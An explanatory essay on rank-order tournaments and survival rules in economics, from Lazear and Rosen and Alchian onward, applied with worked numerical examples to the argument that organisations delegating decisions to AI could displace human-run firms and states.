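# Rank-order tournaments and selection intensity in models of firm and state survival

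## What does it mean to say that only the top performers survive?

A rank-order tournament is a contest in which the reward depends on finishing place, not on the margin of victory. A sprinter who wins by a hundredth of a second gets the same gold medal as one who wins by a full second. The idea entered economics as a theory of pay when Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, analysed wages that depend on a worker's rank in the firm rather than output. In other models, the prize is survival. Firms or states compete in rounds, and only those near the top go on to the next round.

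Survival contests of this sort matter to a debate about delegation to AI, which means letting AI systems make decisions that people in an organisation used to make or approve. Suppose that organisations that delegate do slightly better than those that don't, and that only the best performers survive. Then human-run firms and states, where people still make or approve the main decisions, will disappear, even if they perform almost as well as their rivals and nobody wants them gone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a version of this argument about the pressure to reduce human involvement: "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not."

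That conclusion depends on two separate assumptions, one about how much delegation helps and the other about what happens to an organisation that does slightly worse than its rivals. A small disadvantage can be harmless or fatal, depending on what a model assumes about survival.

### An example with 10,000 firms

Suppose an industry has 10,000 firms. People run 5,000 of them, and the other 5,000 have delegated their main decisions to AI. Each firm's yearly profit is the average for its type plus luck, which covers everything the type does not explain, such as a warehouse fire, a big customer going bankrupt, or a product that happens to catch on. Human-run firms average $10 million, and delegating firms average $11 million.

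Whether an extra million is a lot depends on how far luck moves firms' results from their average. The usual measure of this is the standard deviation, or spread. Results that follow a bell curve cluster around the average and thin out evenly on both sides, more slowly when the spread is larger. In an example from the National Library of Medicine's *Finding and Using Health Statistics*, a class averages 75% on an exam, with a standard deviation of 5 points. About 68% of the students score between 70 and 80, 95% between 65 and 85, and 99.7% between 60 and 90.

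Suppose the spread of luck among the firms is $10 million. Roughly two thirds of the human-run firms then finish any given year between zero and $20 million, and roughly two thirds of the delegating firms between $1 million and $21 million. The efficiency edge, the average advantage in results from delegating, is $1 million, or a tenth of the spread of luck. Stating the edge as a share of the spread lets us apply the same figure to exam marks or the growth rates of countries. On the exam it would be half a point, an average of 75.5 against 75, and a teacher would struggle to tell the two classes apart by their marks. Likewise, a randomly chosen human-run firm does better than a randomly chosen delegating firm nearly half the time.

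The figure of one tenth is illustrative, not an estimate of how much AI helps anyone. The example also simplifies by assuming that luck affects both types equally and is drawn anew each year, while the edge stays constant.

### Three survival rules

A model also needs a survival rule to determine which firms stay in business, or which states continue to exist, after each round.

One possible meaning is a loss threshold, under which any firm that makes a loss closes, whatever its rank. In the example, about one in six human-run firms closes, as does a slightly smaller share of the delegating firms. The number of closures depends on conditions that year. If a boom raises every firm's profit by $20 million, only about a dozen of the 10,000 firms make a loss, and the two types continue to coexist.

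If the worst-performing tenth of firms close each year, a thousand close in the boom and in a slump alike, and nearly all of those that close in the boom are profitable. Human-run firms make up somewhat more than half of the thousand because their average performance is slightly lower than the other group's. This is a mild form of top-share survival, in which the highest-ranked competitors survive, up to a fixed share, and the rest leave. Geneticists call this truncation selection.

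The harsh form of selection keeps only the top performers, say the best 1 per cent. Of 10,000 firms, a hundred remain, and all of them had a very good year, mostly through luck. Yet the delegating firms' small average advantage matters more here than it does near the middle of the distribution. Two bell curves that sit slightly apart are almost indistinguishable around their averages. Far to the right, where there are few firms of either type, the delegating firms' curve is higher by a much larger proportion, so they form a clear majority of the hundred.

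The three cases have the same profits and the same edge, but they differ in selection intensity, which is how strongly a difference in results changes the chance of surviving. If only firms that lose money fail, an extra million barely improves a firm's chances in a good year. It helps appreciably if only 100 of 10,000 firms can survive.

### Rank and level

A firm's level is its result in dollars, and its rank is its place among its competitors. Suppose a human-run firm earns $10 million this year, $12 million next year and $14 million the year after, while the industry average rises from about $10 million to $20 million. The firm earns more each year but falls in rank. Under a loss threshold it is safe, but under top-share survival it eventually closes, even though its profits are higher than ever.

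Businesses commonly improve without gaining rank. Warren Buffett, who controlled the textile company Berkshire Hathaway, described this in his 1985 letter to shareholders, quoted in GuruFocus' *Warren Buffett's Early Letters*. Proposals for large investments that would cut the mills' costs kept arriving, and each looked like an immediate winner. But rival mills were making the same calculation, and "viewed collectively, the decisions neutralized each other and were irrational."

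Rank and level are related, though, because a firm's profit depends partly on what its rivals do. If competitors cut their costs and pass the savings on to customers, the market price falls, and a firm that has changed nothing can start losing money. Alchian (1950) described survival in both ways within a few lines of *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the source of the idea that markets select firms as nature selects organisms. He wrote that firms that suffer losses disappear, but also that "as in a race, the award goes to the relatively fastest."

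*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, shows how far a loss rule can go without any ranking of firms. In its model, people and copies of an AI system sort themselves into competing firms, and every active firm has to break even. The worked example involves no luck. In one version, AI firms enter and the price falls, but all fourteen people in the economy keep their jobs because their pay drops instead (the specialists' wage goes from 4.15 to 2.90, in units where running one AI copy costs 1). In another version, the AI is better and the lowest wage people will accept is higher, and firms staffed only by people vanish. Expecting human-run firms to disappear therefore doesn't require believing in a rank rule, but it does require believing that the cost gap is large enough and that people cannot absorb it by accepting lower pay.

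### Three things that "elimination" can mean

The simplest meaning is that a particular firm closes. In the example, firms of both types close whichever rule applies, so we can't judge the merits of delegating from a single closure.

The claim that the human-run type vanishes is much larger. It means that there are still 10,000 firms, but people make the main decisions in none of them. Alchian was explicit that his predictions were also about the whole population of firms, whose characteristics change even if no individual firm does.

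Even the harshest survival rule does not by itself eliminate a type of firm. Suppose the top hundred firms stay and 9,900 newcomers fill the empty places, half of them human-run and half delegating, as at the start. The industry will be split almost evenly the next year, and still will be a century later. Human-run firms dwindle towards nothing only if the newcomers resemble the survivors, an assumption called replacement by copying. Each round then begins with a slightly larger share of delegating firms. Arguments about competition often leave this assumption unstated, though their conclusions depend on it as much as on the survival rule.

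The remaining meaning is conversion, in which a human-run firm itself delegates to AI and so stays in existence. Its name, owners and customers may stay the same. A shareholder would be right to say that the firm survived, and someone worried about human control would be right to say that a human-run firm no longer exists.

Berkshire Hathaway's history shows that a company can survive when its original business does not. As Nieman Lab (2016) recounts, Berkshire was a New England textile business when Buffett bought control of it, and within two years he was turning it into a holding company with more of its money in insurance than in textiles. The mills closed in the mid-1980s, but the company continued. The parallel with AI is loose, since Berkshire changed its line of business and a firm that converts to AI changes who makes the decisions, but in both cases a count of surviving companies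 would not show what had disappeared.

Imas and colleagues model both routes numerically. In the first, they hold the AI's coordination ability just below that of the best human coordinators and raise its task skill from 3 to 3.4, on a scale where a human specialist scores 9 in one task and 1 in the other. A firm that employs both people and AI gradually reduces its human specialists from 4.58 (the model allows fractions of a worker) to none, and continues as an AI-only firm. In the second, they hold task skill at 4 and raise coordination ability. Near a coordination score of 0.85, AI-only production becomes cheaper than human-only production, the human-only firms disappear, and specialist employment drops from twelve to zero in one step. They present these as scenarios that follow from their assumptions, not as forecasts. Their "human-only" firm is also a narrower category than a human-run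 firm, which may use plenty of AI as long as people make or approve the main decisions.

The distinction affects what counts as evidence, since low closure rates among firms would be reassuring about closures but weak evidence about conversion. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives an extreme case, a single-period model of identical firms in which each firm finds it more profitable to replace workers with AI and "no firm can afford to be the one that holds back." There is no weaker type of firm for competition to eliminate, yet the pressure to automate is at full strength. The paper is about layoffs, not decision-making, but the same reasoning would apply to a firm that wanted to keep people in charge.

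### Why the survival rule needs an argument

A dairy farmer who breeds only from the best tenth of the herd practises top-share survival by ranking the cows and choosing a cutoff. Nobody does this to an industry. A company goes under when it cannot pay its debts, whatever its rank that year. Anyone who writes "the top 10 per cent survive" into a model of firms is therefore assuming that some process selects firms by rank, and should explain what that process is.

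*Market Competition and Selection*, a survey by Blume and Easley (2007), describes two mechanisms that economists have proposed for market selection. A firm that funds its operations from past earnings will use them up if it keeps losing money. If a firm depends on outside investors, they may refuse to put in more money or withdraw what they put in. Both mechanisms act directly on losses. They select by rank only if some further condition holds, for example that investors have limited money and give it all to the firms with the best results.

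The mechanisms also do not reliably favour the more efficient firm. In a model by the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, the fittest firms come to dominate by reinvesting their earnings, but Blume and Easley point out that the model holds prices fixed and gives every firm the same technology. Once prices respond to which firms are growing, the order of profitability can change, and Blume and Easley's earlier work found that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found that a firm run to maximise its expected payouts to owners will pay out its profits above a certain point and keep only a limited reserve, so a long enough run of bad years will bankrupt it. The decision rules that give a firm the best chance of survival have lower expected payouts. The efficiency edge in the running example is only a higher average, which does not guarantee a better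 chance of survival.

Sometimes a top-few rule follows from a model. In Imas and colleagues' worked example, the best size for an AI firm is about seven copies when AI systems coordinate roughly as well as the average person, which leaves room for many firms. Past a certain level of coordination, output per copy keeps rising with size, and a single giant AI firm takes over any market large enough to absorb its output. In a small market, human-only firms still persist alongside firms that mix people and AI. Whether one firm or several thousand survive in this example depends on the returns to size and on how much customers want to buy.

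Ranking low is less closely tied to disappearing for states than for firms, because no bankruptcy court or investor can shut a country down. Kulveit and colleagues write that countries relying on humans for defence, economic development or regulation might find themselves at a significant disadvantage. To conclude from this claim about rank that human-run states would disappear, one has to add a survival rule for states. Conquest, collapse and imitation of stronger neighbours would each supply a different rule.

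## What did Lazear and Rosen show about rewards paid by rank?

A vice-president's salary may triple on the day they are promoted to president. This is hard to explain if wages simply match what people produce, because skills don't triple in a day. Lazear and Rosen explained the president's salary as a prize. It gives everyone lower down a reason to acquire skills in the hope of winning it, whatever the president produces once in the job.

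Lazear and Rosen's paper is about how employers can motivate people, not about who survives. But it contains a formula for how much a given advantage improves the chance of finishing ahead, and any model of survival by rank needs such a formula.

### Skill, luck and two prizes

Two workers each produce a career output q = μ + ε, where μ is skill and ε is luck. Each worker chooses a skill level when young and acquires it through training, at a cost C(μ) that rises ever more steeply. Luck averages zero, has a standard deviation of σ, and is independent between the two workers. Employers can see output but not how much of it came from skill. They sell each unit for a price V.

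In an invented example, a unit sells for $10,000 and a skill of μ units costs $500 × μ² in training, so one more unit of skill costs about $1,000 × μ. If employers pay by the piece, competition for workers pushes the rate up to the full $10,000. Workers keep training as long as another unit of skill costs less than that, so they stop at 10 units. Each then produces $100,000 on average and has spent $50,000 on training. Economists call this result efficient because no other skill level leaves a larger surplus over training costs. In symbols, V = C′(μ), where V is the price of a unit and C′ is the marginal cost of skill.

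If the employer instead pays by rank, the worker who produces more gets a fixed prize W₁ and the other gets W₂. Worker j beats worker k if the gap in skill, μⱼ − μₖ, is larger than the difference in luck, εₖ − εⱼ. If G(x) is the probability that the difference in luck is smaller than x, worker j wins with probability G(μⱼ − μₖ).

A little more skill raises this chance at a rate of g(μⱼ − μₖ), where g is the density of the luck difference, meaning the height of its curve at that point. The gain from winning is W₁ − W₂, so a worker trains until the marginal cost of skill equals (W₁ − W₂) × g(μⱼ − μₖ). Because the two workers are alike, they choose the same skill, the gap is zero, and the condition becomes

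C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0).

Only the spread between the prizes affects how much workers train. The level of the prizes affects only whether they want to enter. Both workers train hard to get ahead, but neither gains an advantage, so luck alone decides who wins.

If each worker's luck is drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the difference between two workers' luck also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation σ√2. The height of that second curve at zero is g(0) = 1/(2σ√π), or about 0.282/σ. If σ is 4 units of output, g(0) is 0.0705, so another unit of skill raises a worker's chance of winning by about 7 percentage points. For that increase to be worth $10,000, the gap between the prizes has to be about $141,800. Competition among employers forces the two prizes to average $100,000, the value of what each worker produces. The winner therefore gets $170,900 and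 the loser $29,100, and both train to 10 units, as they would under the piece rate.

Employers have no reason to offer a bigger spread. With a spread of $160,000, workers would train to 11.3 units, and the extra training would cost more than it produced. Each worker would have about $49,200 left on average after training costs, down from $50,000, and would leave for an employer with a smaller spread.

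Piece rates and contests work equally well for risk-neutral workers, who care only about their average income, so an employer can choose whichever is easier to run. Lazear and Rosen thought that piece rates suit salespeople, whose output is easy to count, and that contests suit executives, because it is often cheaper to rank them than to measure how much each contributed.

For workers whose dislike of risk fades as they get richer, Lazear and Rosen calculated that contests were slightly better than piece rates when luck had a small effect on results, and worse when it had a large one. Workers with more income from other sources preferred contests even when luck mattered somewhat more. Under another standard assumption, that dislike of risk is the same at every income, piece rates were always better.

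### What a small edge is worth

An employer can use g(0) to decide how large a prize spread to offer. It also determines how much an existing advantage raises a contestant's chance of winning. For the 10,000 firms, where luck has a spread of $10 million, g(0) is 0.0282 per million dollars. Delegating firms average $1 million more than human-run ones, which raises their chance of winning a two-way contest from 50% to 52.8%, so the human-run firm still wins 47.2% of the time.

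If luck varied half as much, the same million would be a fifth of the spread, and the contestant with that edge would win 55.6% of contests. A contestant with an edge of half the spread would win 63.8%, and one with an edge equal to the whole spread would win 76%.

The density is highest at zero and falls on both sides, so an extra million matters most when two firms are level. A firm that trails or leads its rival by $20 million gains only about one percentage point from the same million. The incentive to adopt a slightly better way of making decisions is therefore strongest among evenly matched competitors.

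### Contests need luck

Lazear and Rosen say in a footnote that "contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor." Without enough luck, the model may have no equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning an outcome in which each worker chooses a definite amount of training and neither wants to change it.

The example breaks down in this way if σ falls from 4 units to 2. The right spread is then $70,900, with prizes of $135,400 and $64,600. If both workers train to 10 units, each expects a prize of $100,000 and spends $50,000 on training, which leaves $50,000. A worker who skips training does better, collecting $64,600 for losing and spending nothing. But once one worker has dropped out, the other needs only about 4 units of skill to win comfortably, so the first does better to come back with 6 or 7. The two then keep training more to beat each other until dropping out is again the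 better choice.

Lazear and Rosen then assume that an equilibrium exists. This assumption matters when applying the model to cases where luck is small and a slight edge nearly always wins. The formula for the odds still holds in those cases because it follows from the normal distribution alone, but the model's account of how contestants respond no longer applies.

### Shocks that hit everyone

A supervisor who underrates everyone by the same amount doesn't change who comes first, and neither does a bad year for the whole company, because the difference between two workers' outputs stays the same. A worker on a piece rate bears the shared shock as well as personal luck. Lazear and Rosen compare the variances. Under the piece rate, the relevant variance is σ², the variance of individual luck, plus the variance of the shared shock. In a contest it is 2σ², because the opponent's luck matters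 too. A contest is therefore less noisy when the shared shock varies more than individual luck does.

They also consider paying workers against a fixed standard, with a high payment for output above a certain mark and a low one for output below it. This too can lead to efficient training, and without a shared shock it is less noisy than a contest because only one worker's luck affects the result. An edge of a tenth of σ raises the chance of clearing a mark set at the average from 50% to 54%, but raises the chance of beating an opponent only to 52.8%. In a bad year, though, nearly everyone may miss the mark, and the employer can't tell whether the workers are to blame.

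Green and Stokey (1982), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, compared contests with individual contracts for one employer with many workers who dislike risk. Without a shared shock, the best individual contracts beat the best contest, which only adds other people's luck to each worker's pay. If the shared shock is spread widely enough, the contest is better, because output is then a poor measure of effort. With enough workers, an employer who can't observe the shock but ranks the workers does as well as one who can observe it, because rank in a large group is a very accurate guide to a worker's output with the shared shock taken out.

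Paying workers for meeting a fixed standard is like letting firms survive if their losses stay below a threshold, while paying workers by rank is like letting only a top share of firms survive. Ranking cancels shocks that affect everyone, so a slump doesn't put an employee's bonus at risk. For the same reason, a boom doesn't help a slightly less efficient firm survive when firms are ranked, as it would under a loss threshold.

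### When one contestant is weaker

The workers in the basic model are identical, but the debate about delegation concerns competitors who differ. Lazear and Rosen also consider workers who differ in how much their training costs. For example, the efficient skill level might be 10 units for strong workers, whose training costs less, and 8 for weak ones. If each group competed in its own league and σ were 4 units, the prize spread would be $141,800 in both leagues, but the average prize would be $100,000 in the strong league and $80,000 in the weak one.

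If employers can't tell the two groups apart, weak workers won't stay in their own league. A weak worker who enters the strong league with 8 units of skill wins 36.2% of the time and expects about $80,400, slightly more than in the weak league, and can do better still by training less. The average prize in the strong league is higher by the full gap in output, but a weak entrant's chance of winning falls slightly less than in proportion to that gap. The stronger workers bear the cost of this entry. Lazear and Rosen conclude that prizes alone can't sort people properly, and that employers will look at credentials and past performance instead.

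Contests between unequal players also distort effort. Extra skill changes the result most in close matches, and players of the more common type have more of these because they meet their equals more often. So unless the two types are equally common, the more common type trains too much and the rarer type too little.

If everyone knows who is strong and who is weak, a handicap solves the problem. Lazear and Rosen show that, for small gaps in ability, competition among employers leads to a handicap of half the gap. A strong worker paired with a weak one shares less prize money because the pair produces less. In the example, the pair produces 18 units instead of 20, so the average prize drops by $10,000. The strong worker needs better odds to make up for this, and an advantage of 1 unit is enough. The weak worker therefore gets a head start of 1 unit, not 2, and the strong worker wins about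 57% of the time, compared with 63.8% if there were no head start. Alternatively, the employer can give no head start and offer the weaker worker better prizes.

### Knockout contests

A career is a series of promotions, each open only to those who won the one before. In the working paper *Prizes and Incentives in Elimination Tournaments*, Rosen (1985) asked what prizes would keep people trying equally hard from the first round to the last. The paper became a journal article in 1986.

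In Rosen's elimination tournament, players meet in pairs, and only the winner of each match goes on. In the simplest version, a player's chance of winning is their talent times their effort, divided by the sum of that product for both players. Winning an early match brings both the next prize and a chance at later ones. That chance is worth less as the end approaches, and in the final there are no later prizes to win. Rosen showed that, for equally talented players, prizes should rise by equal steps up to second place and by a larger step for the winner. If the cost of effort rises in direct proportion to effort, the last step is a third larger than the others. With eight players, the prizes could be nothing for losing in the first round, $75,000 for losing in the second, $150,000 for the runner-up and $250,000 for the winner. Real prizes often rise more steeply. In Grand Slam singles tennis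 in 1984, the winner received 19.23% of the purse and the runner-up 9.62%.

The results for unequal players bear more directly on survival. Rosen simulated a tournament with two strong and two weak players, in which a strong player would beat a weak one two times in three if both tried equally hard. Strong players try harder, however, because they have more to gain from advancing. When strong met weak in the first round and the step to first prize was the same size as the step to second, the strong player won 69% of the time. When the step to first prize was eight times as large, the weak player's effort fell by half and the strong player won 76% of the time. A top-heavy reward can therefore widen the gap between contestants by discouraging those who are behind, whereas the formula for an edge treats that gap as fixed.

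Rosen also calculated how quickly such a contest eliminates weak players when nobody knows their own talent and everyone therefore tries equally hard. One round raises the strong players' share of the field, a, by a(1 − a)w, where w is the difference between a strong player's and a weak player's chances of winning when they meet. If the strong player wins two times in three, w is a third, and a field that starts half strong is 58% strong after one round, 66% after two and 74% after three. If w is close to one, the same field is more than 99% strong after three rounds.

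For an edge of a tenth of σ, the same formula gives a w of 52.8% minus 47.2%, or about 0.056. A knockout among 8,192 firms, half of them delegating and half human-run, takes 13 rounds to produce a single winner. The delegating share rises slowly, and the winner is human-run about one time in three. With an edge this small, a delegating winner becomes nearly certain only with many more rounds or a cut of more than half the field each round, and a knockout without newcomers runs out of firms before it can hold enough rounds.

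### Tests in the laboratory

Experimenters can test the theory directly in a laboratory, because there they set the costs, the prizes and the amount of luck. Bull, Schotter and Weigelt ran the first well-known test in *Tournaments and Piece Rates* (1987). They randomly assigned participants to tournament or piece-rate pay and gave them tables showing what each level of effort would cost and could earn.

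The participants did no actual work. In Merlo and Schotter (2003), which used a similar design, randomly paired participants each chose a "decision number" between 0 and 100 in every round. The experimenters added a random number to each choice, and the participant with the higher total won the larger prize. A higher decision number cost the participant more but improved the odds of winning.

For such a design, the theory predicts a specific number. Suppose a decision number e costs e²/100 cents, the prizes differ by 80 cents, and the random number is equally likely to fall anywhere between −40 and 40. Then g(0) is 1/80, an extra point of effort is worth one cent, and both players should choose 50.

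Bull and colleagues found that the theory predicted average behaviour rather well. They had set the pay so that piece rates and contests would call for the same effort, and mean effort was similar under both. But individual choices varied much more in the contests, and behaviour differed a lot between contests with identical rules. A participant on a piece rate only has to compare costs with earnings, while one in a contest also has to guess what a stranger will do.

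These experiments support the claim that people respond to prize spreads and luck roughly as the formula predicts, at least on average and for small sums. They don't show whether real employers choose the right spread, and participants who pick a number from a table may not behave like people deciding how hard to work over a period of years.

### What does not carry over to survival

The efficiency of rank pay depends on someone choosing the prizes. An employer who sets too large a spread between the winner's and loser's prizes loses workers to one who sets a better spread, which keeps the contest from becoming wasteful. When the prize is staying in business, the spread is whatever the firm's future is worth, and nobody has adjusted it to bring out the right amount of effort. Lazear and Rosen's result therefore gives no reason to think that a race for survival among firms is efficient. Nor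 does anyone automatically offer the weaker side a handicap, as employers in their model would. A government might, for example by subsidising human-run firms, but for its own reasons and not because rivals had bid for those firms' participation.

Losing is also much milder in these models. The loser in the worked example earns $29,100, and workers enter only if they expect to be better off. Even in Rosen's knockout contests, which he calls games of survival, eliminated players receive the prize for the stage they reached.

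Lazear and Rosen also treat a worker's luck as lasting a whole career. In a 1979 version of the paper, they explain that if luck changed every year, workers could save in good years to cover bad ones, the risk would average out, and a contest would serve little purpose. A firm that must survive a cut every year can't average out its luck this way, because one bad year may eliminate it.

The 1981 model explains how hard people try, not which kinds of people remain. It lasts one period, and in its basic form the contestants are identical and only luck separates their results. Losing types don't become less common, and no newcomers copy the winners. Rosen's model does change the mix of contestants, but only among those still competing, and it ends when one is left. The idea of a whole population changing comes from Alchian.

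## What did Alchian say about how firms survive?

In textbook economics, a firm maximizes its profit by producing as long as another unit brings in more than it costs. In 1939, Robert Hall and Charles Hitch argued that businesspeople instead set prices by a rule of thumb based on their full costs. Richard Lester later attacked the textbook account and Fritz Machlup defended it. Armen Alchian, of the University of California, Los Angeles, was explaining their articles to a class when he concluded that it hardly matters how businesspeople think. According to *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008), Alchian thought the point too obvious to publish until his colleague Stephen Enke urged him to write it down.

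### Why "maximise profit" is not an instruction

Alchian also worked for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded mainly by the US Air Force, where he studied the cost of building aircraft. Contractors used a formula to predict how much labour each additional plane would need. Alchian tested it on wartime production and found that, for a run of 1,000 planes, its predictions were off by 25% on average. He concluded that nobody could reliably choose between two programmes whose costs differed by less than the forecast error.

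In his 1950 paper, Alchian applies the same reasoning to every business decision. Suppose a toy company can make another batch of dolls, which will earn either $1 million or $3 million, or launch a board game, which will either lose $4 million or earn $12 million, with both outcomes equally likely in each case. The game has the higher average, $4 million against $2 million, but if it flops, the dolls would have made more money. Alchian calls it "nonsensical" to ask which choice maximises profit, because each has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap.

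The owners can still prefer one gamble to the other, and can say afterwards which choice would have earned the most. But they can't follow "maximise profit" as a rule when they decide.

### Survival by realised profits

Alchian therefore looked at firms' results rather than their owners' intentions. A profitable firm survives, whether its profit came from calculation, habit or a lucky guess. It only has to do well enough against its actual competitors, not make the highest profit it could have. Alchian compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf."

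To show how much selection explains without assuming foresight, Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they choose at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict that before long the only people still travelling will be on it. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the remaining travellers will be on that road instead, even though nobody changed course. The surviving travellers were lucky, though an observer might call them far-sighted.

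His wage example works the same way in an industry. Suppose wages rise and every employer truthfully tells a survey that they haven't changed the size of their workforce. Firms that already used few workers per machine now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up with fewer workers per machine.

### Why a long life is weak evidence of skill

Alchian used an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel to show that some firms can last a long time even when chance matters a great deal. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops playing when the winner of the first toss is back to even. After ten years, Alchian wrote, about a hundred pairs will still be playing. If the players leave the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs will still be playing after a thousand years.

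For large N, the chance that a pair is still playing after N tosses is about √(2/(πN)). Ten years is about 105 million tosses, which leaves about 78 of the million pairs, and a thousand years leaves about 8. Alchian's figures are a little high, but he is right that the number of pairs falls very slowly. Because the chance depends on the square root of N, a tenth of the remaining pairs are still playing after a hundred times as many tosses.

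Under the formula, the longer a pair has lasted, the more likely it is to last another year, as if it had learned from experience, even though every toss is fair. About 4,700 pairs are left after the first day and about 250 after the first year, so a pair that has lasted a day has roughly a 5% chance of lasting the year. A pair that has lasted ten years has a 95% chance of lasting an eleventh.

Alchian concluded that we can't infer anything about a firm's skill from its surviving a hundred years unless we know how many firms started out and how large, risky and frequent their bets were. He added that one might even argue that there are too few old firms for luck to be the only factor in business. Similarly, a handful of very successful firms that delegate to AI can't show that delegation works unless we also count the firms that tried it and failed.

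### Imitation, innovation, and trial and error

The travellers and coin-tossers never learn anything. Alchian then added people who try to succeed, though without giving them perfect foresight.

Owners who can't work out the best action can still see which firms are doing well, so they copy what those firms seem to have in common, such as a standard markup, an accounting ratio or a level of spending on advertising. Copying also gives managers an excuse if they fail, since failing after departing from convention looks reckless.

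Imitation can change an industry without any firm closing. Human-run firms convert if they see that the most profitable companies have delegated their decisions to AI and do the same. Their owners don't have to understand why delegation works, or even be right that it does.

Alchian thought that imitation also produces new ideas, because people copy badly. A firm that misunderstands its rival may stumble on something better, which others then copy. In his comparison with biology, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

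Alchian was more doubtful about trial and error. A firm can find its best policy this way only if it can tell whether each trial succeeded and if every step towards that policy is an improvement. He compared the firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a pile of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to go down before it can reach the top of the pile. If conditions keep changing, the firm can't even compare one trial with the next. If a retailer lets software set its prices in a year when demand is also rising, it finds out whether it is still in business but not which of the two raised its profits.

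### A bar that competitors can raise

Alchian's survival rule is most naturally read as a loss threshold, which competitors can make harder to clear. Whenever he states what a firm needs to stay in business, the requirement is a profit. He calls realised positive profits the *sine qua non* of survival, and he never fixes how many firms can have them. His race analogy could still be quoted to support the assumption that only the top few survive, as could his statement that positive profits go to those who are better than their actual competitors.

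Suppose a town buys 6,000 loaves a day as long as the price is below $5, and each bakery can bake 1,000. Six bakeries, with costs of $2.00, $2.10 and so on up to $2.50 a loaf, supply the town. Four others, with costs from $2.60 to $2.90, can't get in because the six keep the price just under $2.60. Then the four outsiders buy better ovens that save 35 cents a loaf, which lowers their costs to $2.25, $2.35, $2.45 and $2.55. The town still needs only six bakeries, and competition pushes the price to just under $2.40. Two of the outsiders enter the market, and the two established bakeries with costs of $2.40 and $2.50 close, although they bake the same bread at the same cost as before.

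In this town, the same six bakeries survive under the loss threshold and under top-share survival. This happens because the town wants a fixed number of loaves, every bakery makes the same number, and the bakeries undercut one another. If the town would buy 10,000 loaves at $2.60, all ten could stay open. If the ten bakeries served ten isolated villages, even the one with the highest costs could survive as long as its villagers would pay enough to cover them. If flour became so expensive that nobody would pay what bread cost to make, all ten would close, but a rule that keeps the top six would still keep six.

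In the earlier example of 10,000 firms, delegating adds $1 million to an average profit of $10 million. The value of this small advantage changes as survival gets harder. Suppose competition reduces every firm's profit by the same amount, and firms that make a loss close.

| Profit lost to competition, per firm | Human-run firms that survive the year | Delegating firms that survive the year | Delegating share of survivors |
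|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 84.1% | 86.4% | 50.7% |
| $10 million | 50.0% | 54.0% | 51.9% |
| $20 million | 15.9% | 18.4% | 53.7% |
| $30 million | 2.3% | 2.9% | 55.8% |

Selection intensity rises with the bar for survival, so a loss threshold in a very competitive industry can act much like a harsh cut by rank, though probably not for long. If more than four fifths of the firms close, supply falls sharply, prices recover, and the survivors make money again. Closures therefore ease the pressure on the remaining firms under Alchian's rule, but not under top-share survival.

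### Stronger claims by Enke and Friedman

Alchian claimed only that a firm has to be better than its actual rivals to survive. Other economists soon turned this into a claim that surviving firms are close to the best possible.

Enke argued in 1951 that, in the long run, competition leaves only firms that have managed "almost or completely" to find their best position, through luck or skill. Economists could therefore make predictions as if every firm knew how to earn the highest long-run profit. Enke limited this to firms in active competition and excluded industries made up of isolated monopolies, such as bakeries in separate villages.

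Milton Friedman went further in 1953. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) quotes the passage that later economists most closely associate with the idea. Friedman wrote that a business will prosper and gain resources to expand if its behaviour happens to fit informed maximisation of returns. Otherwise, it will lose resources and need outside help to survive. He concluded that natural selection helps to justify the assumption that firms maximise profit.

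Alchian's argument does not fully support this conclusion because competition can only select from what firms have actually tried, as Blume and Easley point out in their survey. If every bakery in a town uses a bad recipe, the bakeries with the least bad recipes will survive. Alchian himself warned that an economist who expects firms to converge on the action they would have chosen with perfect foresight "may be pushing his luck too far."

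Enke and Friedman's version matters for the debate about delegation because, if only the best possible firms survive, any disadvantage eventually puts a human-run firm out of business. In Alchian's version, a human-run firm with a small disadvantage survives as long as its rivals leave it room to make a profit.

### What do firms inherit?

The economist Edith Penrose replied to Alchian in 1952. Levallois describes her two objections in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?* First, an explanation borrowed from plants and animals leaves out businesspeople's motives, even though the search for profit is a large part of what an economist has to explain. Second, the analogy gives the growth of firms an "aura of 'naturalness' and even inevitability" and draws attention away from human decisions and public policy. She cited John D. Rockefeller, who had compared the growth of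 a large business to breeding a perfect rose by sacrificing the early buds around it.

Alchian answered Penrose that his theory stood independently of the biological analogy, which he had added because readers of an early draft thought it would help. Her first complaint applies more to his example of the Chicago travellers than to the whole paper, since the later pages are about people who copy and experiment on purpose. Her second complaint remains even without the analogy, because governments decide how easily firms can enter a market, merge or go bankrupt, so the standard firms must meet to survive is partly a political choice. Late in life, Penrose softened her position and spoke well of evolutionary thinking in economics.

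Another objection, which is harder to answer, is that Alchian never said what plays the part of genes in a firm. Levallois notes this omission and says that Penrose, Sidney Winter and Geoffrey Hodgson all thought it a serious weakness. In biology, survival changes a population because offspring resemble their parents. Suppose instead that every January each of the 10,000 firms tossed a coin to decide whether people or an AI system would make its decisions that year. Even if delegating firms made up 55.8% of the survivors of a harsh year, the next coin tosses would bring their share back to about half. Selection can build up only if firms keep doing whatever made them successful.

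In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Nelson and Winter added an account of what firms inherit. They modelled firms that have certain capabilities and decision rules at any given time and that also search for better ones.

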